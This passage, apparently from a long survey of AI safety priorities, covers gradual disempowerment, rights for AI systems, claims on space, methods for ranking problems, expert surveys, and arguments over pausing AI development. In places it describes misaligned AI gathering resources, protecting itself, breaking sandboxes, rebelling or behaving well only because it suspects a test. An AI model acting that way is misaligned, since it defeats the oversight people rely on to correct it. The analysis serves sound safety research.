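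Alignment doesn't prevent this, because every AI involved may be serving its user faithfully. An honest AI adviser could warn each company director about the trend, but a director who then kept people in charge might lose business to a rival who didn't. The directors would therefore need a rule that binds them all. Such a rule is probably easier to get early. Governments listen to citizens partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and they would need citizens less once AI did most of the work. This meets the second condition, an opportunity that closes early.

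MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves say that competition has been a major force for progress, and they leave open whether people would be worse off overall. Sceptics also have two good replies. First, if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that adoption takes decades, voters will have time to object. Second, people can delegate a task without losing control of it. A city that lets a computer time its traffic lights can quickly go back to the old system. The danger therefore lies in handing over tasks that people could not later take back. Chan and colleagues describe how this could happen in AI research, where people who stop doing the work could lose the expertise they need to find mistakes in it.

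The case for acting now is less developed here than for coups, because it rests mostly on scenarios. Researchers need a measure of how much influence people still have over an institution, and evidence about which functions are hardest to take back. Chan and colleagues would start with AI companies, and suggest that governments consider making them report how much of their research AI does and who oversees it. MacAskill and Moorhouse want developers to build tools that check arguments and make forecasts, so that people can follow events well enough to object. They expect more advanced AI to help later by finding agreements between rivals that human negotiators would miss.

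### What do people owe AI systems?

Nobody knows what makes a being conscious, so companies may create vast numbers of AI systems without knowing whether they can suffer. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that customers who want a companion will pay for an AI that seems to have feelings, while a company that wants an obedient worker has a reason to train its AI to deny having any, whatever the truth is. An AI's reports about itself are therefore poor evidence of whether it has feelings.

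Many familiar rights make little sense for beings that can be copied. If each copy of an AI had a vote, an AI that doubled its copies every day would have more than a billion votes within a month. It is also unclear what would count as death for an AI that someone could restore from a saved file. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the most important work at present is research into which rights would be desirable and under what conditions, and they don't want governments to grant as many rights as possible. They also suggest, as minimum standards, that a sentient AI must be able to express its interests, refuse a task for good reasons and ask to leave its situation.

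MacAskill and Moorhouse only partly address a difficulty with these standards. They say the law should not wait for agreement about which systems are conscious, but a rule that protects sentient AI can't be applied until somebody decides which AI is sentient. If the law instead protected any AI that seemed sentient, companies could avoid the law by training their AI not to seem sentient. Researchers still need to develop a test of sentience that does not depend on how a company has trained its AI to talk.

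Rights also affect the risk of a takeover. In a Forethought paper, Elliott Thornley and MacAskill propose training AI to be risk-averse about resources, so that even a misaligned AI would prefer a modest payment to a rebellion that would probably fail. If the AI again values resources by their square root, a 10% chance of taking everything is worth 0.10, the same as a certain 1% of everything. The offer works only if the AI can own what it earns and expects people to honor the deal. This is one argument for letting AI systems hold property, make contracts and sue. But the same rights would give them a lawful way to accumulate wealth and influence, which could make gradual disempowerment worse.

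Research on rights for AI systems should not be put off, because a government that refuses to grant them is also making a decision under uncertainty. Someone who is confident that AI systems feel nothing will see little point in the research, and may worry that companies would use an AI's legal status to escape blame for what it does. Such doubts are a reason for caution about granting rights.

Early choices may also be hard to undo. James Tillman argues in another Forethought paper that training data, company procedures, users' habits and public expectations could carry today's rules for AI behaviour into much more powerful systems. He wants companies to make later changes easier. Legislators could do the same by having any law on the status of AI expire after a fixed period unless they renew it. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't propose a settled answer on political rights for AI, and it seems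 sensible to leave that question until people know more about what these systems are.

### Claims on resources in space

Space looks like the easiest of the four problems to postpone. MacAskill and Moorhouse include it because a country or company with a temporary lead in technology could claim energy and minerals beyond Earth, and so make its lead permanent without attacking anyone. They compare this to Russia's growth from a modest state in the mid-1500s into an empire 50 times as large by 1900, partly thanks to better weapons. Modern Russia is still powerful, largely because of the land it inherited.

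The opportunity to set rules for outer space may close soon. In March 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse expected governments to make major new agreements on space by around 2027, and the last significant one had lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged. They suggest rules that would take effect only under certain conditions, for example once the space economy reached 1% the size of Earth's. Countries should find such a rule easier to accept if they don't know who will be ahead by then. It would be hard to enforce against a country that was far ahead, but a clear ban would make others more likely to intervene while they still could.

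Later work from Forethought suggests the danger is real but limited. Jordan Stone, Avi Parrack and Moorhouse estimate about an 85% chance that growth in space gives the first mover a big but recoverable lead, and about a 5% chance that it allows the first mover to dominate everyone else. These judgements come from a single institute, and one is by a co-author of the original paper, so independent estimates would be valuable. Researchers also need to work out which sites and orbits a first mover could deny to others.

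Other star systems are a more distant concern, but a mistake there could last much longer. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that whoever settled a star system first could probably defend it, so the first division might be permanent. They would put off deciding how to divide the stars until superintelligent AI can help people think about it. That works only if nobody launches a probe in the meantime, so they want a treaty that forbids missions beyond the Solar System without broad international consent.

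In another Forethought paper, Oscar Delaney and Mia Taylor propose that each probe carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman" to enforce a narrow set of laws wherever it settles. One drawback they discuss is that identical guards could all fail in the same way. Nobody needs to settle the design of such guards this decade. A clause forbidding early launches would require very little of governments, and they could add it to the next space treaty they negotiate.

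## How are problems ranked, and what do experts put first?

A funder may have to choose between a test for hidden deception in AI models and a law to stop a president from using AI to stage a coup. The two have almost nothing in common, so people making such choices often ask the same three questions about every problem: how much solving it matters (importance), how far extra work would advance a solution (tractability), and how little work it already gets (neglectedness).

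### Multiplying three ratios

Loose scores for these qualities are hard to combine, because nobody knows how much neglectedness makes up for a lack of importance. Philanthropists can avoid this difficulty by defining each quality as a ratio:

- importance = good done ÷ percentage points of the problem solved
- tractability = percentage points of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
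- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollars

When a funder multiplies the three ratios, the percentage points and the percentage increase in resources cancel, leaving the good done per extra dollar, which is what the funder wants to know. Neglectedness matters because the same sum increases a small field's resources by a larger percentage. An extra $1 million increases a $10 million field by 10% but a $1 billion field by only 0.1%.

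Suppose a funder compares the problem of careless AI agents that destroy their users' data with the problem of AI systems that are secretly loyal to one person. In this example, the world spends $50 million a year on careless agents and $20 million on secret loyalties (both figures are invented).

| | Careless agents | Secret loyalties |
|---|---|---|
| Good done per percentage point solved | 10 units | 6 units |
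| Percentage points solved per 1% more resources | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Increase in resources per extra $1 million | 2% | 5% |
| **Good done per extra $1 million** | **4 units** | **3 units** |
| Chance that nobody else solves it in time | 25% | 90% |
| **Good done after allowing for this** | **1 unit** | **2.7 units** |

Careless agents score 4 and secret loyalties score 3 before the funder accounts for the chance that each problem will be solved without its money. Companies have a commercial reason to stop careless agents from losing data, and a 75% chance of doing so in time, so that score falls to 1. Hardly anyone has a commercial reason to look for secret loyalties, so that score falls only to 2.7, which puts secret loyalties first.

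A funder can easily make this correction twice by mistake. If the $50 million already included everything companies were going to spend on careless agents, the neglectedness ratio would reflect some of their effort, and multiplying by 25% as well would penalise the problem too heavily.

The formula also multiplies errors. If each of the three estimates could be three times too high or too low, the result could be wrong by a factor of 27 in either direction. A funder can therefore learn almost nothing from one problem scoring 4 and another scoring 3, though a hundredfold difference is probably meaningful.

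Nobody can guess how tractable some problems are. Developing a test of whether an AI can suffer, for example, might take $1 million of research or $10 billion. Suppose the cost is equally likely to fall in each of the four tenfold ranges between those figures. Raising total spending from $10 million to $100 million then adds 25 percentage points to the chance of a solution. Raising it from $100 million to $1 billion adds another 25 points, but takes ten times as much money. This is a reason to spend a little on many neglected problems before spending a lot on any of them.

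### How neglected is AI safety?

By one count, about 1,100 people worked full-time at AI safety organisations in September 2025, roughly 600 on technical research and 500 on policy, advocacy and similar work. The person who made that count had found about 400 in 2022. Both figures are probably too low, because they leave out many academics and most Chinese research groups. One university centre was counted as having 10 technical safety staff, but a member put the number at 18.

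Funding has grown faster. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a website where donors publicly fund projects, lists 13 funders. Its figures add up to about $570 million in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026. Many of these figures are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because one funder gives to another. They also leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

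More than half of the 2026 total comes from Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical safety, security and training new people. The organisation expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, and it committed $352 million in August alone, more than in all of 2025.

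If total funding has roughly tripled, an extra dollar now increases the field's resources by only about a third of the percentage it did in 2025. It would also do about a third as much good if the problems were still as important and tractable as they were then. But both have probably changed, because the incidents of 2026 gave researchers real failures to study, which makes some problems more tractable, and more powerful AI makes most of them more important.

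Money may also be the wrong thing to count, because the main shortage may be of people to direct it. A hiring post from Coefficient Giving, *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to spend tens of billions of dollars in the next several years but have few advisers to find good projects. A new grant-maker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. Manifund estimates that the 13 funders have a total of only about 140 staff for this work. Coefficient Giving had a reason to stress the shortage because it was trying to recruit, but the staff numbers support its claim.

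Beginners are less scarce than experienced people. Between 2,000 and 2,500 people should finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026, about twice as many as worked in the field a year earlier, by the count above. The field is short of people who can start an organisation or judge a project, so funders might do better to measure neglectedness in hours of experienced work. To rank problems, they would also need figures for each one, because the totals for people and money don't show how much goes to testing for deception or to preventing coups.

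### Which research is worth paying for?

Surveys can supply some of the missing estimates. For the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues asked specialists to rate 105 areas of technical research (*Expert Survey*, 2025). They invited 515 researchers between December 2024 and February 2025, and 53 took part. Each person rated only areas they knew, about five on average.

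Respondents rated their agreement with two statements about each research area on a scale from 1 to 5. The importance statement was that solving the area's main challenges would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or costing more than $10 billion. The tractability statement was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings, for a maximum score of 25.

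| Research area | Score | People who rated its importance |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting which new abilities appear as models grow | 21.25 | 3 |
| Testing whether models can help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 20.22 | 3 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, awareness of the situation and persuasion | 20.19 | 4 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 19.70 | 9 |
| Testing hacking skills | 19.13 | 4 |
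| Finding hidden abilities | 18.59 | 16 |

A single different rating could change the order at the top. All three people who rated the importance of predicting new abilities gave it a 5. If one of them had given it a 3, the area would have scored 18.4 and fallen from first place to sixth. The same change by one of the nine people who rated the monitoring of agents would have lowered that area's score by less than a point.

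The broad pattern in the rankings is more reliable than the exact order. Nine of the 15 highest-ranked areas involve evaluating, detecting or monitoring harm, as do the areas respondents agreed on most. That fits the case for putting informative tests first among the technical problems that need a discovery. Theoretical work on how neural networks learn ranked near the bottom.

Even so, respondents were not neutral. O'Brien and colleagues recruited mainly by inviting first authors of important papers in each area and asked people to rate the areas they knew best, so many were probably judging whether their own field deserved $10 million. The survey was anonymous, so nobody can check how much this bias raised the scores. All but one of the 53 respondents found at least one area both important and tractable. O'Brien and colleagues read this as a strong sign of good opportunities, but it could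 equally show that researchers believe in their own work.

The score also doesn't measure good done per dollar. Someone can strongly agree that two areas would "significantly reduce" a risk even if one would halve it and the other would cut it by a tenth. An area rated 5 for importance and 3 for tractability scores 15, while one rated 4 for both scores 16. But if each step in importance meant ten times as much good, and each step in tractability meant twice as much progress, the first area would be five times as valuable as the second. Neglectedness has no separate score, although the tractability question covers part of it because it refers to extra money.

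The limit of $10 million over two years put expensive work at a large disadvantage. Controlling who can use a model and securing its interfaces scored 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability. O'Brien and colleagues listed such security work separately, as a long-term opportunity for bigger budgets. That list may be more useful than the main one to a funder that commits $352 million in a month.

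### Which risks are largest?

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, compared risks instead of research areas. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their answers. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries took part, and 214 completed all three rounds.

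The experts considered 24 risks, from loss of privacy to AI that pursues its own goals. For each one they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, catastrophe, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. They did this once assuming no new measures against AI risks, and again assuming pragmatic, cost-effective efforts by organisations and governments.

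Without new measures, the average estimate for 18 of the 24 risks was at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With such efforts, five stayed above 10%:

- dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design (12%)
- weapons and cyberattacks (12%)
- environmental harm (12%)
- inequality and unemployment (11%)
- concentration of power (11%)

These percentages are alarming, but many of the catastrophes they cover would be far from existential. For comparison, a single severe hurricane can cause more than $100 billion in damage. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with much higher thresholds, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

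Readers also can't simply combine the probabilities of the 18 risks, because the risks aren't independent and one event could count under several of them. For example, an AI that helped someone make a biological weapon would belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the combined risk and warn against inferring it.

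Some of the harm might also happen without AI. A reader of Slattery's *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), a summary by one of the researchers, asked how different the estimates would have been if they had covered harm from all causes, not only AI. Experts might link AI to almost any large harm simply because people now use it almost everywhere. The question matters most for environmental harm and unemployment, which have many other causes.

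The five risks that stay above 10% are not necessarily the best ones to work on. They are the ones for which the most danger remains after pragmatic efforts, and a funder also needs to know how much danger those efforts remove. Saeri and colleagues report these changes:

| Risk | No new measures | Pragmatic efforts | Reduction in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | about 10 |
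| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% | about 10 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | about 9 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | about 17% | 9% | about 8 |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% | about 7 |

Competition between developers is not on the list of five, but experts expected efforts against it to achieve about as much as efforts against any other risk. This is only weak evidence about tractability, because nobody defined the efforts and each expert may have imagined different ones. Larger risks can also be reduced by more, even if they are no easier to reduce.

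Special effort may also add less than the reductions suggest. The first scenario holds current practices fixed for five years, but companies and governments would probably take some of the "pragmatic" measures anyway.

The study did not cover which measures work or what they cost, so the experts' risk estimates can't show whether any particular rule would help. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the project's website, still concludes that AI needs enforceable rules. That may well be right, but it relies on an argument about incentives, that companies bear the cost of caution while the public bears most of the harm.

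The panel also has weaknesses. Some experts nominated themselves, 79% came from Europe or North America, and between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. People who specialise in a danger may overestimate it. The scale left out harm to AI systems, so Saeri and colleagues warn against reading the low score for AI welfare as a judgement that it is unimportant.

In one question, every expert chose the three risks that concerned them most from the full list, which avoids the problem of specialists rating only their own subjects. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by concentration of power with 23.5%. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%, so even the top risk was chosen only about twice as often as it would have been by chance.

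### Where should the next dollar go?

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on existential risk, surveyed its attendees. They published the answers of the 59 who agreed to publication. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 at 25%.

The survey asked whether people working on existential risk should direct more or less effort to various dangers than they do now. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more effort on takeover by people using AI, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. The average answer was +0.78 on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). For takeover by misaligned AI, the average was −0.14, slightly in favour of less effort. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned AI, while those who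 expected it later leaned clearly towards less.

Respondents also chose up to three fields that they thought most needed significantly more resources. They most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, campaigns aimed at companies, and relations between China and the United States. Technical safety research ranked tenth of 14, chosen by 15% of respondents, or about nine people.

The attendees who didn't cast those nine votes may still have thought technical research important. Someone could consider it the most important field and still want the next dollar to go elsewhere because it already gets so much. One respondent wrote that their answers mainly reflected which issues seemed most neglected. Another considered what would happen anyway, the same test that reversed the order of the two invented problems. This respondent wanted less effort on AI-enabled bioterrorism because they expected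 national security agencies to deal with it. They thought those agencies were less likely to prevent an authoritarian takeover, because the takeover might well come from the agencies themselves.

Critics objected to who was invited. One argued that the organisers had chosen people who already shared an outlook, which he guessed covered about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. The organisers had also recommended essays by prominent members of the group that called for more work on takeover by people. He thought polling the same audience and reporting that leaders agreed would mostly draw more attention to people who were already widely heard.

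An organiser replied that a meeting about existential risk should invite people who worry about it. The organisers had recommended some essays at first but soon ranked essays by attendees' votes, and some of the early recommendations did poorly. Many attendees had probably answered the survey before reading any essays, though he lacked full data. He accepted that the effect was real but thought it was smaller than the critic suggested.

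Another critic named five schools of thought that the group might have missed, including academic machine learning and the campaign to pause AI. An attendee thought about half of these schools were decently represented. So the survey is reasonable evidence of what one influential network wants to fund next, but weak evidence of what AI safety experts in general believe.

The wording is a separate problem. Some respondents may have assumed a fixed budget, so that more for one danger meant less for another, while others may have voted for more of nearly everything. The critic suggested that this mixture could explain the slightly negative result for misaligned AI.

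### Why the lists differ

Much of the difference comes from the questions:

| | O'Brien and colleagues | Saeri and colleagues | Summit survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it asked | Would $10 million of research in this area help? | How likely is this risk to cause a catastrophe? | Should this get more or less effort than now? |
| Harm in question | Over 100 deaths or $10 billion | Over a million deaths, $100 billion or comparable damage | Existential catastrophe |
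| Who answered | 53 people, mostly in machine learning | 272 specialists in AI risk | 59 people who lead work on existential risk |
| What came first | Predicting and testing dangerous abilities | Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks | Takeover by people using AI; advocacy |

One person could agree with all three lists. She might put the chance of an AI-enabled weapons or cyber catastrophe at 20% and think that testing whether a model can help make weapons is an excellent use of $10 million. She might still want people who work on existential risk to spend less on preventing bioterrorism, because she expects governments to pay for those tests.

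The results also depended on which options each survey included. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately left out governance, so preventing a coup could not appear on their list, however important their respondents thought it. Power concentration ranked high in both surveys that included it, although one drew on hundreds of specialists in many kinds of AI risk and the other on a small network. This agreement makes its high rank more credible, but many members of the two groups probably read the same research, so it is weaker evidence than if they had reached their views separately.

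Respondents answered all three surveys before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 and before most of this year's increase in funding. The attack might have made them more worried about misaligned AI, or more confident that monitoring would catch it. The extra money has probably made some fields less neglected than they were when summit attendees voted.

### Is survival the right goal?

Even perfect surveys would not settle what should count as "good done". Bostrom proposed that people who want to benefit the world impartially should, as a rule of thumb, maximise the chance of an acceptable outcome, meaning one without an existential catastrophe. He called this rule Maxipok. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a Forethought paper, argues that following it can make the future worse.

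Its main example is a world in which terrorists could use biological weapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero. It would also reduce cultural diversity and make authoritarian control permanent, so that the future was 5% less valuable at all later times. If the future without such a government is worth 100 units as long as humanity survives, then

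value without a world government = 99% × 100 = 99

value with a world government = 100% × 95 = 95

Under Maxipok, the world government is the better choice because it removes the risk of extinction, but it lowers the expected value of the future by four units. The paper divides the effect of any action into the part that comes from changing the chance of catastrophe, here a gain of one unit, and the part that comes from changing how good the future is if there is no catastrophe, here a loss of five.

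Bostrom's rule would work if nearly all possible futures were either close to worthless or close to the best possible, because only the chance of landing in the good group would then matter. *Beyond Existential Risk* considers three reasons to believe this:

- **Any decent civilisation might gradually approach the best one.** But an immortal dictator could discover what is morally right and not care.
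- **There might be a limit to how good a future can be, so that most surviving civilisations come close to it.** But there seems to be no matching limit on how bad a future can be, so futures could still vary enormously.
- **The best use of resources might be a thousand times better than ordinary uses, so that every other future is almost worthless by comparison.** The paper takes no side on whether this is true. Even if it is, several groups might divide the resources and only some might use them well, so the future could have any value in between.

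The argument also requires that people today can change the distant future in some way other than preventing catastrophe. According to the paper, they could because advanced AI could make this century's institutions, values and distribution of power permanent. This would raise the priority of institutional problems such as power concentration and claims on space. At the summit, work on making the future better, beyond ensuring survival, scored +0.51.

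In practice, the 5% loss in the example would be very hard to estimate. People who disagree about religion and politics can agree that extinction would be terrible, but they will disagree about which values should shape a permanent government. That gives a funder some reason to prefer preventing catastrophe when the two goals look about equally promising, but it doesn't justify ignoring an obvious harm, such as permanent authoritarian control.

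Thorstad, who also criticises forecasts of runaway AI progress, asks whether preventing extinction is worth as much as its supporters claim. In *High risk, low reward*, he begins with a simple model. Each century of human life has value *v*, and in each century there is the same chance *r* of extinction. The expected value of the future, *W*, is the chance of surviving this century multiplied by what survival brings, which is one century plus the same prospects again:

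*W* = (1 − *r*)(*v* + *W*), which gives *W* = *v*(1 − *r*) ÷ *r*

With a 20% risk in every century, the future is worth only four centuries of human life. With a risk of 0.1%, it is worth 999. Surviving this century is worth *v* + *W*, which equals *v* ÷ *r*. If someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, the chance of survival rises by *f* × *r*, so

gain = (*f* × *r*) × (*v* ÷ *r*) = *f* × *v*

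Halving the risk is worth half a century whether the risk starts at 20% or 2%. A more dangerous world has more risk to remove, but the people saved can expect a shorter future, and these two effects cancel out. If a project instead removes one percentage point of risk, it is worth ten times as much when the risk is 2% as when it is 20%.

The result changes if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.1% from then on. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, the same cut is worth only about a tenth of a century, because humanity would almost certainly die out later anyway. Thorstad therefore asks for a reason to expect risk to fall soon and stay low. He finds the hope that humanity will become wiser too vague. He also doubts an economic argument that richer societies will spend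 enough on safety, partly because it assumes they will spend their money in the best way.

Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI itself will end the dangerous period, saying that it raises too many questions for one paper. But that possibility is central to choosing which AI problems to work on. If people would be much safer after developing superintelligent AI without disaster, getting through that transition could have enormous value. Anyone who relies on this argument, though, has to explain why the same AI would not also create new weapons and dangers.

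AI safety doesn't need astronomical stakes to be worthwhile. Cutting a 20% risk of extinction to 18% would save about 160 million of today's 8 billion people in expectation. Thorstad's argument hardly changes the ranking of problems that could cause extinction, because it reduces the value of solving all of them. But it makes harms that people would survive, such as mass unemployment, relatively more important.

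In the same model, permanent improvements are worth less when the risk of extinction is higher, because they last only as long as humanity does. Making every future century 5% better is worth about 50 centuries of human life if the risk is 0.1% a century, but only a fifth of a century if it is 20%.

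## Is research enough, or must development slow down?

Ranking problems helps only if researchers can solve the chosen ones in time. Some people think researchers can't, however well funders choose, and conclude that the world must slow or stop AI development.

### Only one real test

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI make the most pessimistic case in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Engineers adjust a huge number of an AI's internal values until it behaves well in training, rather than writing its goals directly, and nobody can reliably read from those values what it will want once it is far more capable. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence made this way to want something its makers never intended. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) draw on earlier work by Bostrom to explain why that would be dangerous. Intelligence can serve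 any goal, so it does not make an AI friendly. Any open-ended goal also gives an AI a reason to protect itself and gather resources. People need many of the same resources and would lose a fight over them.

Research might still prevent this if engineers could learn from their failures, as they do with aircraft. But an AI that can take over the world differs from every system they have practised on, and if their methods fail on it, they can't try again. Yudkowsky and Soares think reliable methods are so far away that building a superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. According to Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), they want nations to enforce a global ban on advanced AI, on the computing infrastructure for it and on research into better algorithms.

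Even Rohin Shah, who is much more optimistic, accepts that methods tested on weaker systems must still work once AI can take over. The two sides disagree about how much developers can learn from the weaker systems. Anthropic's success in reducing sandbox-breaking suggests that developers can train out a fault they have seen, but it is little evidence that their methods will work on a system that could take over. Nobody has seen the methods fail on such a system either, so near-certainty that they will fail is also hard to justify. Hubinger, who also calls alignment unsolved, gave estimates that imply a risk well below one half.

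### Problems that alignment leaves open

Michael Dickens argues for a pause for reasons that would hold even if researchers solved alignment. His essay *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* covers other ways AI could ruin the future, such as misuse, the mistreatment of AI systems or animals, gradual disempowerment and serious moral error. If transformative AI arrives within ten years, he expects ordinary research to leave these problems unsolved. He argues that nobody can tell how far this work has progressed or how much remains, and that philosophers have made little progress on similar problems in 300 years.

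There are also several of these problems, and failure on any one could be catastrophic. Suppose there were six, each with a 70% chance of being solved in time. If those chances were independent, the chance of solving all six in time would be only about 12%.

Dickens therefore looks for ways to make it more likely that somebody solves them, and considers four:

- People could study which approach is most promising, as his essay does. This soon becomes less useful, because at some point they must choose a plan and carry it out.
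- Governments could pause AI. Companies at least work on alignment, but they mostly ignore these other problems, so more time could matter a great deal. However, most people care little about the welfare of AI systems or wild animals and might not use the time well.
- Developers could build human-level AI and use it to solve the problems before they build anything stronger. That AI would have to be reasonably well aligned and refuse unethical requests. It would probably also be better at AI research than at philosophy, so an intelligence explosion would come before the answers unless somebody stopped it.
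- Researchers could try to make a superintelligence solve the problems itself. But to train an AI in philosophy, they must be able to judge its work. Experts can tell Kant from a student, but Dickens doubts that they can say whether Kant is better than Hume. He knows of nobody working on this full-time, and companies would still have to adopt the results.

Even an AI that worked out the right ethics might not act on it. Dickens points out that nearly all moral philosophers consider factory farming wrong, yet it continues. An AI that does what people want could understand the philosophers' arguments and still run the farms.

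He concludes that a pause is the best of the four, although he doubts that it is achievable or would help. Readers of an earlier version, *We won’t solve non-alignment problems by doing research*, objected that an aligned superintelligence would solve the other problems. Another commenter replied that people use "alignment" to mean either that an AI works out what is ethical and does it, or that it does what people ask. Almost all research aims at the second, which would leave the farms running. Someone else thought that most of the listed problems could be solved, and that several were matters of governance more than philosophy.

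Dickens's argument is much stronger for moral questions than for institutional ones. Governments don't need to settle philosophical questions to forbid early missions to other stars or to stop officials from using AI in a coup. Partial progress on such problems is also valuable, so the 12% chance of solving everything understates what research can achieve. A researcher who works on the concentration of power gave a more practical reply, which was that they wanted a global pause but had no idea how to help bring one about, while they had some idea how to make power less concentrated.

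### The cost of waiting

Opponents of a long delay don't have to believe that the risk is small. Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure disease and ageing. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. If everyone had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. If the only choice is to launch superintelligence now or never, launching gives people a longer expected life whenever

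(1 − risk of catastrophe) × 1,400 > 40

which is true of any risk below about 97%.

Developers can also wait. Safety research then lowers the risk, but about 2.5% of people die each year in the meantime. The expected number of years left to someone alive today is

years lived while waiting + chance of surviving the wait × chance that the launch goes well × 1,400

Suppose the risk is 20% now and research halves it every year:

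| Wait | Risk at launch | Chance of surviving the wait | Expected years of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 100% | 1,120 |
| 1 year | 10% | 97.5% | 1,230 |
| 3 years | 2.5% | 92.8% | 1,269 |
| 5 years | 0.6% | 88.2% | 1,233 |
| 10 years | 0.02% | 77.9% | 1,099 |

The best wait is about 2.6 years. Waiting ten years almost removes the risk but is worse than launching immediately, because more than a fifth of the people alive today would die before then.

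In this model, a long delay is worthwhile only if the risk is very high and research reduces it at a moderate or slow pace. If the risk is 80% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about 14 years. If the risk is 99% and research makes no progress, the best choice is never to launch. So Yudkowsky and Soares could accept Bostrom's reasoning and still want a ban, because they disagree with him mainly about the risk.

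The results also depend on how much AI would extend life. If it added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk in a choice between launching now and never launching would fall from 97% to 33%. People who value the near future more would wait longer. In Bostrom's basic model, launching immediately is best if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, but if future years are discounted by 3% a year, it is best to wait 29 years.

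The most serious objection is that Bostrom counts only people who are alive now. Waiting ten years instead of three loses the lives of about 15% of those people, or 1.2 billion, and cuts the risk of catastrophe by about 2.5 percentage points. If a trillion people could live in the future as long as there is no catastrophe, that cut saves about 25 billion lives in expectation. Bostrom acknowledges that existential risk becomes a central concern if future people count, and leaves the analysis to later work. Thorstad's criticism applies here too, since the longer wait is worth much less if humanity would soon die out for some other reason.

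### A planner who would rather not build it

Growiec and Prettner also weigh the benefits of AI against the risk of extinction, but their planner is sometimes far more cautious. The planner can keep economic growth at 1.75% a year, or build AI that brings much faster growth but may kill everyone at once. Suppose AI would raise growth to 30% a year and the planner discounts future welfare by 1% a year. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, the planner accepts up to a 69% risk of extinction. If people are more averse to risk, the planner accepts a risk of only about seven in a million.

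The risk-averse planner is so cautious because welfare has a ceiling:

welfare = 1 − 1 ÷ consumption

Consumption here means a multiple of the minimum that a person needs to survive. The paper's results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum, which already gives them 99.998% of all the welfare that wealth can bring. AI could therefore add almost nothing, and any more than a tiny chance of death would outweigh the gain. If people consumed only ten times the minimum, the acceptable risk would be about 3% by the same calculation. So nobody should take the figure of seven in a million literally, but even 3% is lower than many experts' estimates of the risk.

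Growiec and Prettner's results differ from Bostrom's mainly because the AI in their model makes people richer, whereas the AI in his lets them live 35 times as long. Someone who expects AI to cure ageing would accept more risk than Growiec and Prettner's cautious planner does. Both sets of results still give safety research a high value. Growiec and Prettner find that large spending on it is justified even if extinction is unlikely, and in Bostrom's model it is the only reason to wait.

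### What a delay needs from researchers

If research stopped in the worked example, the risk would stay at 20%, and a one-year wait would lower expected life from 1,120 years to 1,093. A pause that left safety researchers without money or without access to strong models could therefore be worse than no pause.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, uses a similar argument to explain why he opposed slowing down in 2023 and favours it now. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so researchers could have learned little about those dangers from them. Current models show many of the faults that matter, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His argument is a good reason to time alignment research carefully, but a weaker reason to have put off work on international agreements.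 People could have spent those three years developing ways to check that everyone had slowed down, which didn't require stronger models.

Developers also need research to tell them when it is safe to continue. Bostrom adds safety tests to his model, so that developers launch early if the tests go well and wait longer if they don't. In one scenario, testing raises the average wait from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 but slightly raises the risk. Testing improves the expected outcome in both scenarios, but only if developers act on the results. If a dangerous AI system behaves well because it suspects it is being tested, developers could end the pause too soon.

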